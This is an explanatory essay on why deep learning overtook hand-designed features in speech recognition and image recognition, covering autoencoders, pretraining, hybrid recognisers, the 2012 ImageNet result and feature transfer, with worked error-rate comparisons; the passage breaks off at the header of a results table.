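# Why deep learning spread from speech and image recognition into language processing

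## What was claimed for learned representations around 2012

Deep learning is a form of machine learning in which a neural network learns its own way of describing its input. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units with adjustable connections between them. Until about 2009, most systems that transcribed speech, recognised objects in pictures or analysed sentences used descriptions that specialists had designed. Over the next four years or so, deep networks overtook such systems, first in speech recognition and then in image recognition, and researchers reported gains in music and written language too. Some of those researchers took this spread across subjects as evidence that the descriptions a network learns capture something general.

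*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012, revised until 2014) lists successes of learned representations near its beginning. In speech recognition, deep networks had cut the error rate on four standard tests by about 30%. In music, networks had beaten the best earlier systems at transcribing recordings in which several notes sound at once. Networks held the records for reading handwritten digits, and in 2012 one cut the error rate on ImageNet, a test with photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, from 26.1% to 15.3%. The entries for language were more numerous and more mixed: labelling the words of a sentence, predicting the next word, translating, detecting paraphrases, choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word, and judging the sentiment of a text. The last entry was transfer, which means using what a system learned on one task or kind of data to do better on another.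 Systems that learn representations had won two transfer competitions in 2011.

### Representations, and how experts used to design them

A representation is the set of numbers a system computes from its input before making a prediction. A photograph reaches a computer as a grid of brightness values. If the cat in it moves ten pixels to the left, many of those values change, though the picture still shows the same cat. A word reaches the computer as an index in a dictionary, which carries almost no information about the word's meaning. Engineers therefore used the raw input to compute quantities, called features, that they expected to matter. The final predictor could then be simple, often just a weighted sum of the features. Much of the work went into designing the features. In *Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides, Bengio (2013) put feature engineering at 90% of the effort in industrial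 machine learning, which is best taken as a rough figure.

In speech recognition, the usual system cut a recording into short slices called frames and computed a few numbers for each frame, describing how the sound's energy was spread over low and high frequencies. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a sum of bell-shaped curves, then estimated which fragment of a speech sound the frame belonged to. Yu, Seide and Li (2012) point out in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* that such models have difficulty with long lists of features, such as those of several neighbouring frames combined. This restricted what designers could usefully put into the representation.

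For images, Bengio and colleagues cite the features that David Lowe published in 1999. Lowe's method finds distinctive points in a picture and describes the small patch around each by the directions in which brightness changes. This description stays much the same when the object appears larger or rotated. A popular approach then sorted the patches into a fixed set of categories and represented the picture by how often each category occurred in each part of it.

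Text required the most elaborate hand-designed features. In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) describe the standard approach to semantic role labelling, the task of marking who did what to whom in a sentence. In "John ate the apple", John is the eater and the apple is the thing eaten. The older systems first ran a parser, a program that draws the sentence's grammar as a tree. For each node of the tree, they then computed features such as its part of speech, its most important word, whether it was to the left or right of the verb, the path through the tree between it and the verb, and whether the verb was active or passive. One group added 12 further types of feature in 25 variants. Collobert and colleagues call the choice of features "a completely empirical process", guided first by linguistic intuition and then by trial and error.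 Researchers had to repeat this process for each new task, and the best systems used more engineered features for harder tasks. Collobert and colleagues credited the approach's success to the linguistic knowledge that researchers put in.

### Layers, gradient descent and pretraining

A neural network replaces the designed step with a learned one. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x* and computes a new list

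*h* = *s*(*Wx* + *b*),

where *W* is a table of weights, *b* a list of offsets and *s* a fixed non-linear function, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. Each number in *h* is a feature. The next layer takes *h* as its input, and a deep network has several such layers. The function *s* is small but necessary. Without it each layer would be a linear operation, and a chain of linear operations amounts to a single one, so extra layers would add nothing.

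During training, a network's weights start at random values and the network makes predictions on examples with known answers. Backpropagation then computes, for every weight in every layer, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and each weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the error. *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) compares this to going downhill in a landscape where each position is one setting of the weights and the height is the average error. In practice each step uses only a few examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. Because the lower layers are adjusted along with the top one, their features come to suit the prediction without anyone having specified them.

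This procedure needs labels, and for many tasks labels are scarce. An autoencoder does without them. It is a network that learns to reconstruct its own input from an internal code, and it has two halves:

*h* = *s*(*Wx* + *b*) and *r* = *s*′(*W*′*h* + *d*).

The first half of an autoencoder, the encoder, turns the input *x* into a code *h*, and the second half, the decoder, turns the code into a reconstruction *r*. Training reduces the difference between *r* and *x*, and *h* then serves as a representation. If the code is as long as the input, the network can copy the input, reach zero error and learn nothing useful. One remedy is to make the code shorter. The network can reconstruct a 784-pixel image from 100 numbers only if it exploits regularities in the images. Another remedy is to damage the input, for example by setting some pixels to zero, and train the network to restore the original.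 To fill in the missing pixels, it must use what it has learned about how the parts of such images fit together.

Autoencoders also offered a way to build deep networks, which researchers had long found hard to train. Geoffrey Hinton's group introduced the method, unsupervised pretraining, in 2006, using a probabilistic relative of the autoencoder called the restricted Boltzmann machine. In the autoencoder version, the researcher trains one autoencoder on unlabelled data, keeps the encoder and discards the decoder. The encoder's codes become the training data for a second autoencoder, whose encoder becomes the second layer, and so on. Finally, the researcher puts a predictor on top and trains the whole stack on the labelled examples. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) concede that pretraining may extract many kinds of structure irrelevant to the final task, but they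 think this does little harm when computation is cheap and labels are expensive.

Opinion of layer-by-layer pretraining had already changed by 2012. Bengio and colleagues report that it brought little or no improvement when labelled collections were large and training was long enough. The network behind the ImageNet result did not use it and was trained on more than a million labelled photographs. That result is the most striking on the list that introduces the review, and it came from supervised learning, although the review is largely about unsupervised learning.

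### Why learned features might be general

The review's argument for generality starts from priors, the assumptions a learning method makes before it has seen any data. Bengio and colleagues hold that some priors fit almost every task in perception and language, and that a learned representation is a convenient place to build them in. The most basic is smoothness, the assumption that similar inputs should usually get similar outputs. Many older methods relied on smoothness alone and predicted the answer for a new case from the closest training examples. According to the review, this is not enough for hard problems, because the number of rises and falls in the function to be learned may grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors, and these methods need examples near each rise and fall.

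The further priors are assumptions about those factors, and none is specific to sound, images or words. One is that data arise from several causes that vary more or less separately, as an image arises from the lighting and the shapes and materials of the objects. Another is that different tasks share some of these causes, so a feature that tracks shape should help both with naming an object and with judging its orientation. A third is that many of the causes that explain the input also explain the label, which is the justification for learning from unlabelled data first. The last is that concepts form a hierarchy, with abstract ones defined in terms of less abstract ones, which is the argument for using several layers.

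The items on the review's list remain assumptions, and the review presents the advantage of learned representations in transfer as a hypothesis that the competition results seem to confirm. Bengio repeated the list in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) and warned that the factors that explain most of the input may obscure those that explain the answer. In a speech recording, for example, the speaker's voice and the microphone strongly affect the signal, but a transcriber needs the words. A network trained only to reconstruct recordings may therefore use much of its code to represent the voice and microphone. He proposed using labels while learning the representation.

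A second part of the argument is that distributed representations are efficient. A representation is distributed when it describes each input with several features that can vary independently, and each feature helps to describe many inputs. In an example from Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, "Tuesday" and "Thursday" have very similar lists of numbers, so whatever a network learns about one day largely applies to the other. Clustering, by contrast, assigns every input to exactly one group, and the groups have nothing in common.

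The review compares clustering with yes-or-no features by counting how many regions of the input each can distinguish. If the input is three numbers, each input is a point in three-dimensional space. Clustering gives each region a centre and assigns each point to the nearest one, so eight regions need eight centres of three coordinates each, or 24 parameters. A yes-or-no feature is a flat plane with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other, and it needs four parameters, three weights and an offset. Three planes that meet at a single point divide the space into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 regions with only 12 parameters. The difference grows quickly with more inputs and features. With 20 of each, 420 parameters can define 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 regions, for which clustering would need about 21 million parameters.

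Ignoring the size of the input, clustering with a number of parameters proportional to *N* distinguishes a number of regions proportional to *N*. A distributed representation of the same size distinguishes up to 2^*k* regions, where *k* is the number of features active at once. In a dense representation all the features can be active, so *k* equals *N*. Reaching 2^*k* regions requires enough input dimensions. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions rather than eight.

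A simple predictor on top of those 20 features has 21 numbers to adjust, one weight per feature and an offset, so it cannot give a million regions a million unrelated answers. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) makes the same point about deep networks, which would grossly overfit, that is, memorise their training examples, if their regions were independent. Sharing features between regions lets a system make a guess about regions where it has no examples. A system that has seen hats, beards and glasses separately has some basis for handling a bearded man with a hat and glasses. Whether the guess is good depends on whether such factors really combine freely in the world, so the counting argument relies on the prior about separate causes.

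Depth adds another kind of re-use, because many features in a higher layer can draw on the same feature in a lower one, and the number of paths through a network can grow exponentially with its depth. In 2009, Bengio's *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* cited theoretical results suggesting that the functions behind vision and language may need deep networks. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) extended the counting of regions to deep networks and showed that stacked layers can divide the input space into exponentially many. But *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proved that in networks with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units. Its experiments suggested that the counts also stay far below the exponential maximum after training. The exponential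 counts come from specially constructed networks, so they are weak evidence about why the networks of 2012 did well.

Bengio and colleagues concluded from their priors that methods that assume so little about the subject should be "potentially applicable to any high dimensional problem". In the same passage they called adding knowledge about the subject an almost sure way to improve a system, and they asked researchers to keep track of how much of it each system uses. The ImageNet network used a good deal of such knowledge. Its layers applied the same feature detectors at every position in the picture, which makes sense for photographs because an object can appear anywhere in the frame.

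### Comparing gains, and what they could prove

The review's list is hard to compare as it stands. It gives a proportional improvement for speech, two raw error rates for ImageNet and, for translation, a rise of almost two points in BLEU, a score for how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. A common scale is the relative error reduction, the drop in error rate divided by the old error rate:

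relative error reduction = (old error − new error) / old error.

Where a test reports accuracy, the error rate is 100% minus the accuracy.

Take the speech test RT03S, which consists of recorded telephone conversations. Its measure is the word error rate: the number of words that a transcript substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. The older system, or baseline, scored 27.4% and the deep network 18.5%. The drop is 8.9 points, and 8.9 / 27.4 = 0.325, so the network removed about 32% of the errors. (Yu and colleagues give 33%, presumably from unrounded figures.)

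The size of the reduction depends heavily on the baseline. The 32% figure isolates the effect of changing the model, because both systems learned from the same 309 hours of speech and transcribed each call in a single pass. Yu and colleagues also report their group's best result with the older kind of model, 18.6%, from a system that had about six times as much training speech, made several passes and adapted itself to each speaker. Against that system the reduction is about half of one per cent, so the network had just matched the older method's best result with far less data and no adaptation.

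Even many large reductions in error would not settle the claim of generality, because "general" can describe either the learning procedure or the features it produces. The speech network learned from telephone calls and the ImageNet network from labelled photographs, and neither used anything the other had learned. Such results show that a similar procedure works on different material, but only transfer can show that features learned in one domain are useful in another. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that testing features on one task gives an incomplete picture, since the features might do worse on others.

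## Speech recognition

Deep networks made their first large gains in speech recognition. These experiments are easier to interpret than most because researchers replaced one component of an existing recogniser with a network and left the rest almost unchanged.

### The older recogniser, step by step

A recogniser of the 2000s split speech into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, each beginning 10 milliseconds after the one before, so a second of speech gave about 100 frames. It measured the energy of each frame in bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates pitches. It converted these measurements into 13 numbers, most of them mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). It then added how fast each number was changing and how fast that change was changing, which made 39 numbers per frame.

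A hidden Markov model described the order of sounds in speech. It divided each phone, a speech sound such as the vowel in "cat", into three states that correspond roughly to its beginning, middle and end. The model assumes that a speaker moves through the states in order, staying in each for a few frames, and that each possible move has a fixed probability. The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only sound, so the recogniser must infer which state produced each frame.

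The vowel in "cat" differs from the vowel in "man" because neighbouring sounds affect how the mouth forms it. Large recognisers therefore had separate states, called context-dependent states, for each phone with each possible pair of neighbours. This gave far too many states to learn, so designers merged those that sounded alike. One recogniser for Microsoft's Bing voice search covered 53,000 phones in context with 761 merged states.

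A Gaussian mixture then scored how well a frame *x* fitted a state *s*:

*p*(*x* | *s*) = *c*₁*N*₁(*x*) + *c*₂*N*₂(*x*) + … + *c*ₘ*N*ₘ(*x*).

Each *N* is one of the mixture's bell-shaped curves, and the weights *c* add up to one. A frame close to the centre of a curve gets a high score. The Bing recogniser had 24 curves for each state.

Finally, the recogniser searched for the words *W* and the sequence of states that gave the largest value of

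*p*(*W*) × the product, over all frames *t*, of *a*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ) × *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ).

Here *a* is the probability of moving from one state to the next, and *p*(*W*) is the probability of the words regardless of the sound. A language model supplied *p*(*W*) from counts of short word sequences, and recurrent networks later helped by rescoring the candidate transcripts. The formula assumes that each frame depends only on its own state. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (2009), Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton call such assumptions unrealistic but note that they keep the search manageable.

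The same three researchers explain a weakness of the mixtures in *Acoustic Modeling using Deep Belief Networks*. Suppose the low frequencies of a frame can have any of 20 patterns and the high frequencies, independently, any of 30. Each curve in a mixture must describe the whole frame, so the mixture needs 20 × 30 = 600 curves and learns each from a small fraction of the data. A model with a distributed representation, which has separate features for the two bands, needs only 20 + 30 = 50 features.

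### Replacing the mixtures with a network

The hybrid recogniser keeps the states, the transition probabilities, the language model and the search. Only the mixtures go. In their place a network takes a window of frames, often 11, which amounts to 11 × 39 = 429 input numbers. It has one output per state, and its last layer turns the raw outputs *z* into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*(*s* | *x*) = exp(*z*ₛ) / (the sum of exp(*z*ₖ) over all states *k*).

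The probabilities refer to the frame in the middle of the window, and the five frames on either side provide context.

Training the network requires a correct state for every frame, and there are too many frames to label by hand, so the older recogniser supplies the labels. Given a recording and its transcript, it finds the most probable way to assign the frames to the states that the transcript implies.

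One mismatch remains. The search needs the probability of the sound given the state, and the network gives the probability of the state given the sound. Bayes' rule connects them:

*p*(*x* | *s*) = *p*(*s* | *x*) × *p*(*x*) / *p*(*s*).

The recogniser drops *p*(*x*) because it is the same for every candidate transcript and so cannot change which one scores highest. This leaves *p*(*s* | *x*) / *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the state's share of the training frames.

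Take a single frame, with invented numbers, and suppose the network spreads the remaining 0.10 of probability over other states:

| State | Network's probability | Share of training frames | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Middle of "s" | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 |
| Middle of "f" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |

Silence has the highest probability, but it is also common in recordings. Given this frame, silence is only 2.5 times as likely as usual, while "s" is 15 times as likely. The search multiplies the score of every path that passes through "s" at this frame by 15, and of every path that is silent there by 2.5. A silent path can still score highest if the surrounding frames and the language model raise its score enough.

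Without the division, the frequency of each state would count twice, because the transition probabilities and the language model already reflect how common each sound is. *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2012) found the division very important when the training recordings contained long silences. It made little difference on some other tasks.

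### Results from TIMIT to YouTube

TIMIT is a small collection of recorded sentences on which researchers can test new methods with little computation. The task is to transcribe phones instead of words. In 2009, Mohamed and colleagues trained networks on 462 speakers and used 24 others for the final test. The networks' outputs were 183 context-independent states, three for each of 61 phones. The best network had a phone error rate of 23.0%, against 24.4% for the best earlier method they list, a relative reduction of about 6%.

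The older approach soon narrowed the gap. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that researchers reached an error rate of 21.7% with mixtures by importing techniques from larger recognisers. Networks then reached 20.7% with a different input, and 20.5% with a more elaborate first layer introduced by Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*. The best network's error rate was still only about 6% lower than that of the best mixture system. Hinton and colleagues also warn that improvements on TIMIT may not carry over to large tasks.

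TIMIT was important partly because it showed what kinds of errors different systems made. Deng (2015), in *From Speech Recognition to Language and Multimodal Processing*, recalls that Microsoft compared a neural network with a model of how the vocal tract moves, and that the two had nearly the same overall accuracy. The network made many more mistakes on short vowels, which Microsoft's researchers traced to its long input window, but did substantially better on most other sounds. Deng credits this analysis with encouraging early industrial investment.

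The first success with a large vocabulary came on Bing voice search, where people spoke the names of businesses and places into their phones amid noise, music and side conversations. Dahl, Yu and colleagues first presented the experiment in *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs* (2011) and described it more fully in a 2012 article. They had 40 hours of recordings and used 24 for training. They counted a query as wrong if any word in it was wrong, and the average query had about two words.

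A network with five hidden layers got 30.4% of the test queries wrong. The mixture system got 39.6% wrong when each mixture was trained only to fit its own state's frames, and 36.2% after further training to reduce phone errors. The network made 23% fewer errors than the first version and 16% fewer than the second, which is the better comparison because the baseline is stronger. The network also did better than a mixture system that had only the first kind of training but used about 2,100 hours of speech. That system got 37.1% wrong, although most of its transcripts came from users' clicks and were only about 90% accurate.

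In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft applied the same method, with 9,304 states, to Switchboard, a public collection of telephone conversations. This experiment produced the RT03S result. On a second test, the word error rate fell by almost the same proportion, from 23.6% to 16.1%.

Hinton and colleagues wrote their 2012 article jointly for groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, and collected results on five large tasks. Google's two results also appear in *Application Of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks To Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*. The table lists them with the 2009 TIMIT result, in order of the network's training data:

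| Task | Network's training speech | Older system's error | Network's error | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIMIT (phones) | 462 speakers | 24.4% | 23.0% | 6% |
| Bing voice search (queries) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| English broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |
| Switchboard, RT03S | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Switchboard, second test | 309 hours | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
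| YouTube | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 hours | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |

The older system in the Google voice input row was trained on much more speech than the network, so the 23% probably understates the network's advantage.

Deng reports that in Microsoft's experiments the relative advantage of networks grew steadily with the amount of data, from TIMIT to voice search to Switchboard. This pattern does not hold across the full table, since YouTube had over four times as much speech as Switchboard and showed a much smaller gain. Among the large tasks, the gains correspond more closely to how the baseline treated speakers. On broadcast news and YouTube, the older systems already adjusted their features to each speaker's voice, the network received adjusted features too, and errors fell by 7% and 9%. On the other large tasks the baselines did not adjust for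 speakers, and errors fell by 16% to 32%. A network may have gained much of its advantage by learning to discount differences between speakers, which the most elaborate older systems already did by design.

### Why similar networks had not won in the 1990s

Researchers had been building hybrids of neural networks and hidden Markov models since the late 1980s, usually with a single hidden layer and context-independent states as outputs. Some included context, but they split the prediction into a phone and a broad class of neighbouring phones. Dahl and colleagues describe the resulting gains over Gaussian mixture models as small.

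Networks with more layers were hard to train. Backpropagation passes an error signal down through the layers, and this signal tended to shrink on the way, so the lower layers learned slowly. Computers were also too slow. Even in 2011 the Bing network took about four days to train on a graphics processor, a chip that performs many simple calculations at once, and would have taken about three months without one. By contrast, engineers could spread the training of mixtures over many machines. Mixtures were also easier to adapt to new speakers, and researchers had spent two decades improving them. So around 1999 many speech researchers kept the mixtures and used networks only to supply additional features.

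Deng adds that by 2009 the field had collected more labelled data than any other discipline. The Bing experiment suggests that the choice of states also held the older hybrids back. A network with one hidden layer, no pretraining and context-dependent states got 68.0% of development queries right, compared with 65.5% for the best mixture system. But that network had 2,048 hidden units and was trained on hardware that didn't exist in the 1990s.

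### What caused the gain

For the Bing network, the largest improvement came from predicting context-dependent states. With one hidden layer, accuracy on the development queries was 59.3% with context-independent states and 68.1% with context-dependent ones. A three-layer network with context-independent states reached only 64.2%, still below the mixture baseline. Context-dependent states explain why hybrids became competitive, but the mixture baseline used the same 761 states, so the remaining advantage must come from how the network scores frames.

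The Switchboard experiment separates the effects of some of the other factors. On RT03S, a network with one hidden layer and a single input frame had a word error rate of 29.4%, worse than the mixtures' 27.4%. Adding five neighbouring frames on each side lowered the rate to 25.7%. Arranging about the same number of weights, 45 million, in seven pretrained layers lowered it to 19.6%. Updating the alignment of frames with states lowered it by another percentage point. After the researchers deleted two thirds of the weights, the final rate was 18.5%.

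Depth is thus the largest single step, at 6.1 points. Hinton and colleagues, however, attribute most of the gain to the networks' use of neighbouring frames and to context-dependent states. The two views are compatible. Both Switchboard systems had context-dependent states, so comparing them cannot show the value of those states, and a deep network may extract more from the same 11 frames than a shallow one. The size of each step also depends on the order in which researchers take them.

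Comparisons between networks of similar size also favor depth, though the effects are smaller. On Bing, a single layer of 16,000 units had slightly more weights than the five-layer network but reached 68.6% accuracy on the development queries, against 70.3%. On TIMIT, *Understanding How Deep Belief Networks Perform Acoustic Modelling* (Mohamed, Hinton and Penn, 2012) reported a phone error rate of 24.5% for one layer of 2,048 units and 23.6% for four layers of 512.

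The choice of input also affected accuracy. MFCCs suit Gaussian mixtures because the conversion makes the numbers roughly independent, which lets designers use simple curves. Networks do not need this independence. When Mohamed and colleagues gave their best TIMIT networks the frequency-band energies from before the conversion instead of MFCCs, the phone error fell by about 1.7 points. The band energies had 123 numbers per frame against 39 for MFCCs, so the researchers also tested MFCCs padded with random numbers to the same length. The padded input did worse than plain MFCCs, so the extra length does not explain the gain.

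In *Recent Advances in Deep Learning for Speech Research at Microsoft*, Deng, Li and colleagues found the same on 72 hours of voice search. The best mixture system had a word error rate of 34.7%, compared with 31.6% for a network with MFCCs and 29.9% for a network with band energies. When the input was rawer still, with 256 frequency measurements and no spacing based on human hearing, the error rose to 32.3%. The network could do without the hand-designed step that turns band energies into MFCCs, but it had not learned to replace the hearing-based spacing, which is an important limit on claims about learned representations.

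Unsupervised pretraining helped least, although it had prompted the revival. On TIMIT it improved results by about one point. On Bing it raised the accuracy of a two-layer network from 68.2% to about 69.5% but made almost no difference to a one-layer network. Doubling the unlabelled speech used for pretraining, from 24 to 48 hours, raised test accuracy only from 69.6% to 69.8%, whereas doubling the labelled speech raised it to 71.7%. On Switchboard, pretraining reduced the word error by less than one point, and by even less in networks with five or more layers.

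Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) explain in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that pretraining matters little when labelled data are plentiful, because its main effect then is to give the initial weights a sensible scale, which researchers can set directly. They describe the original recipe as the first that worked, based on "a lot of intuitive guesses". Hinton and colleagues still expected pretraining to help with languages that have little labelled speech.

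For such languages, labelled speech in other languages also helped. Deng and colleagues trained a network on French, German, Spanish and Italian, with shared hidden layers and a separate output layer for each language. They then kept the hidden layers and trained a new output layer on nine hours of American English. The word error rate was 25.3%, against 30.9% for a network trained only on the English, a relative reduction of 18%. This is transfer in the strict sense, since features learned from some languages were reused in another. Because all the data were speech, the result does not show whether such features would help with pictures or text.

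### Speech recognition in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 many leading recognisers had replaced the hybrid with a single network that turned sound directly into text, without a hidden Markov model. An influential example is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on about 680,000 hours of audio. General-purpose AI models could also take speech as input by 2025. On Switchboard, the word error rate had fallen to 13% by 2013 and was close to 5% in 2017. The best systems of 2025 made about two errors or fewer per hundred words on clearly read English. Error rates were still higher for noisy audio, overlapping speakers and languages with few recordings.

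## Image recognition

Neural networks eventually handled the whole task of image recognition, from the pixels to the name of the object, whereas in speech recognition researchers put a network into an otherwise unchanged recogniser. The image networks started with much easier pictures.

### Digits and small photographs

The revival of deep networks in 2006 began with MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Support vector machines, classifiers that separate categories by the widest possible gap, had an error rate of 1.4%, or about 140 of the 10,000 test images. Bengio and colleagues report that a deep network with no built-in knowledge about images later set a record of 0.81%, which is 42% lower. They also give a record of 0.27%, a third of that rate, for a network that applied the same feature detectors everywhere in the image.

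Once the best result on MNIST had fallen to 27 mistakes in 10,000 test images, the dataset was no longer useful for comparing good methods. Researchers had also turned to other sets of small photographs, such as CIFAR-10 and NORB. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels square and show ten kinds of object, while NORB shows toys from many angles and in different light. Many of the systems tested on these datasets stacked several layers trained on unlabelled images. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) tested how well a single layer could perform.

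They cut random patches of 6 × 6 pixels from the training images, evened out brightness and contrast, and removed the correlations between neighbouring pixels. K-means, a standard clustering method, then found *K* cluster centres among the patches. The system described any new patch *x* by *K* numbers,

*f*ₖ(*x*) = max(0, *m* − *z*ₖ),

where *z*ₖ is the distance from *x* to centre *k* and *m* is the average of those distances. A feature is zero when its centre is farther away than average, which is true of roughly half of them. The system computed these features at every position in the image, summed them within each quarter of the image, and passed the 4*K* sums to a linear classifier.

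With 4,000 centres, this system classified 79.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 78.9% for the best deep network in the comparison, which had two layers. On NORB its error rate was 2.79%, against 2.87% for a deep network. These margins are tiny, but the simpler method was also much faster and needed hardly any tuning. Details unrelated to the learning method mattered a great deal. For example, moving the patch two pixels at a time instead of one lowered accuracy by at least three percentage points.

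The blog post *NIPS 2010* (2010) called an early version of the work "The Deep Learning Killer". The work weakened the case for depth more than the case for learned features, since K-means also learns its centres from data. One comparison also supports distributed representations. With 1,600 centres, accuracy was 68.6% when each patch activated only its nearest centre, as in ordinary clustering, and 77.9% when about half the features could be active.

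The single layer did poorly where labels were scarce, reaching only 51.5% accuracy on STL-10, which has 100 labelled images per category. In *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, Coates and Ng then built a network with several layers from similarly simple parts and reached 60.1% on STL-10 and 82.0% on CIFAR-10. Its error rates were about 18% and 12% lower than the single layer's, so the extra layers probably helped, though less than their advocates had hoped.

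### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a far larger collection, with over 14 million photographs in more than 20,000 categories taken from the nouns of WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a hierarchy (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), ImageNet's creators collected candidate pictures through image searches, and about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries labelled them. From 2010, an annual contest used a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training photographs. Each system could make five guesses per photograph, and its answer counted as an error if none of them was right.

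Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won in 2012 with a convolutional network. In such a network a feature detector is a small grid of weights *w* that slides across the image. At position (*i*, *j*) its output is

*h*(*i*, *j*) = *s*(*c* + the sum of *w*(*a*, *b*) × *x*(*i* + *a*, *j* + *b*) over the grid),

where *x* holds the pixel values, *c* is an offset and *s* is the non-linear function. Using the same weights at every position greatly reduces their number. A detector covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours has 363 weights and an offset, while a unit connected to a whole image of 224 × 224 pixels would need 150,528 weights. Between some of the layers, the network keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so the exact position of a feature matters less.

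The Toronto network had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the layer below. It had 60 million weights, most of them in the fully connected layers, and training took about a week on two graphics processors. A network with so many weights could easily have memorised the training set, so the team used dropout, which sets a random half of a layer's outputs to zero during training so that no unit can depend on a particular combination of others.

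The usual summary of the result, a fall from 26.1% to 15.3%, compares the runner-up with the team's most elaborate entry. The official results from ImageNet give the runner-up 26.17%, which rounds to 26.2%, and also list a Toronto entry that used only the supplied images. The team measured a single network separately, on the validation images:

| System | Error in five guesses | Relative reduction |
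| --- | --- | --- |
| Runner-up, hand-designed features | 26.2% | |
| One network | 18.2% | 30% |
| Average of five networks | 16.4% | 37% |
| Average of seven networks, two of them pretrained on extra ImageNet photographs | 15.3% | 41% |

A single network accounts for about 8 points of the nearly 11-point drop, averaging five networks for another 1.8, and adding two networks trained on extra photographs for the last 1.1. The fairest comparison is probably between the five-network average, at 16.4%, and the runner-up from the University of Tokyo, at 26.2%. Both learned only from the supplied images, and both combined several models. The runner-up used a weighted combination of classifiers for four kinds of hand-designed features.

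The gap between the network and the runner-up is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of test images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports 99.9% confidence intervals for the error rate, based on resampling the test set many times, of 16.04% to 16.80% for the network and 25.71% to 26.65% for the runner-up. An analysis by ImageNet found the network ahead in nearly all categories, so the gain did not come from a few easy ones. On a related task that also required a box around the object, the Toronto entry had an error rate of 34.2% and the next team had 50.0%.

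Hand-designed features had lowered the winning error in the ImageNet contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. After 2012 almost everyone switched to convolutional networks, and by 2014 all the leading entrants relied on them. The best error on the supplied data was 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. It reached 2.25% in 2017, the contest's last year for this task, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

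Convolutional networks had been used to read digits since the late 1980s, so their design alone does not explain why the breakthrough came when it did. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) show how much the network depended on labelled data. They trained a close copy of it on smaller and smaller parts of the ImageNet contest's data. Its top prediction was correct 55% of the time with up to 1,300 photographs per category, 48% with 500, and 38% with 250. With 100, it did no better than chance. They did not retune the training for each size, so doing so might have improved some of the results on the smaller sets. Still, many image tasks had fewer than 100 labelled examples per category, and for those the practical question was whether they could reuse features from a network trained on ImageNet.

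### Using ImageNet features on other tasks

In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained their own version of the Toronto network on ImageNet and froze its weights. For each picture in a new task, they ran the network and recorded the outputs of one of its last hidden layers. They then trained a simple linear classifier for the new task on those outputs alone.

On Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, a classifier using the network's features and 30 training images per category got 86.9% right, against 84.3% for a system that combined five kinds of hand-designed features. That is about 17% fewer errors. On a test with 200 species of birds, the network's features combined with an existing method for locating the parts of a bird reached 65.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier system. The gain was smaller on scene recognition, from 38.0% to 40.9%, or about 5% fewer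 errors. This task was the least like the one the network was trained on, because the answer is a place, such as a diner or a mosque, and not an object.

The most dramatic result came from training a classifier to recognise office objects in Amazon's product pictures and testing it on webcam images. The classifier was right 11% of the time with a standard hand-designed feature and 54% of the time with the network's features.

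These comparisons favour the network because it had already been trained on more than a million labelled photographs, and the older systems had not. This hardly matters to a practitioner, who can download the trained network for free. The network's structure also contributed to its performance. Donahue and colleagues mention that the same network with random weights performed about as well on Caltech-101 as traditional hand-designed features.

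Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, pushed the idea further, choosing tasks at increasing distances from ImageNet. They used the features of another contest network, OverFeat, first as they were and then with extra processing. For classification this meant adding cropped, rotated and mirrored copies of each picture. For retrieval, where the system must find other pictures of the same building or sculpture, it meant comparing many parts of each picture and compressing the features. Scores are percentages of correct answers, or average precision for object and retrieval tasks:

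| Task | Best method without a deep network | Network features | With extra processing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
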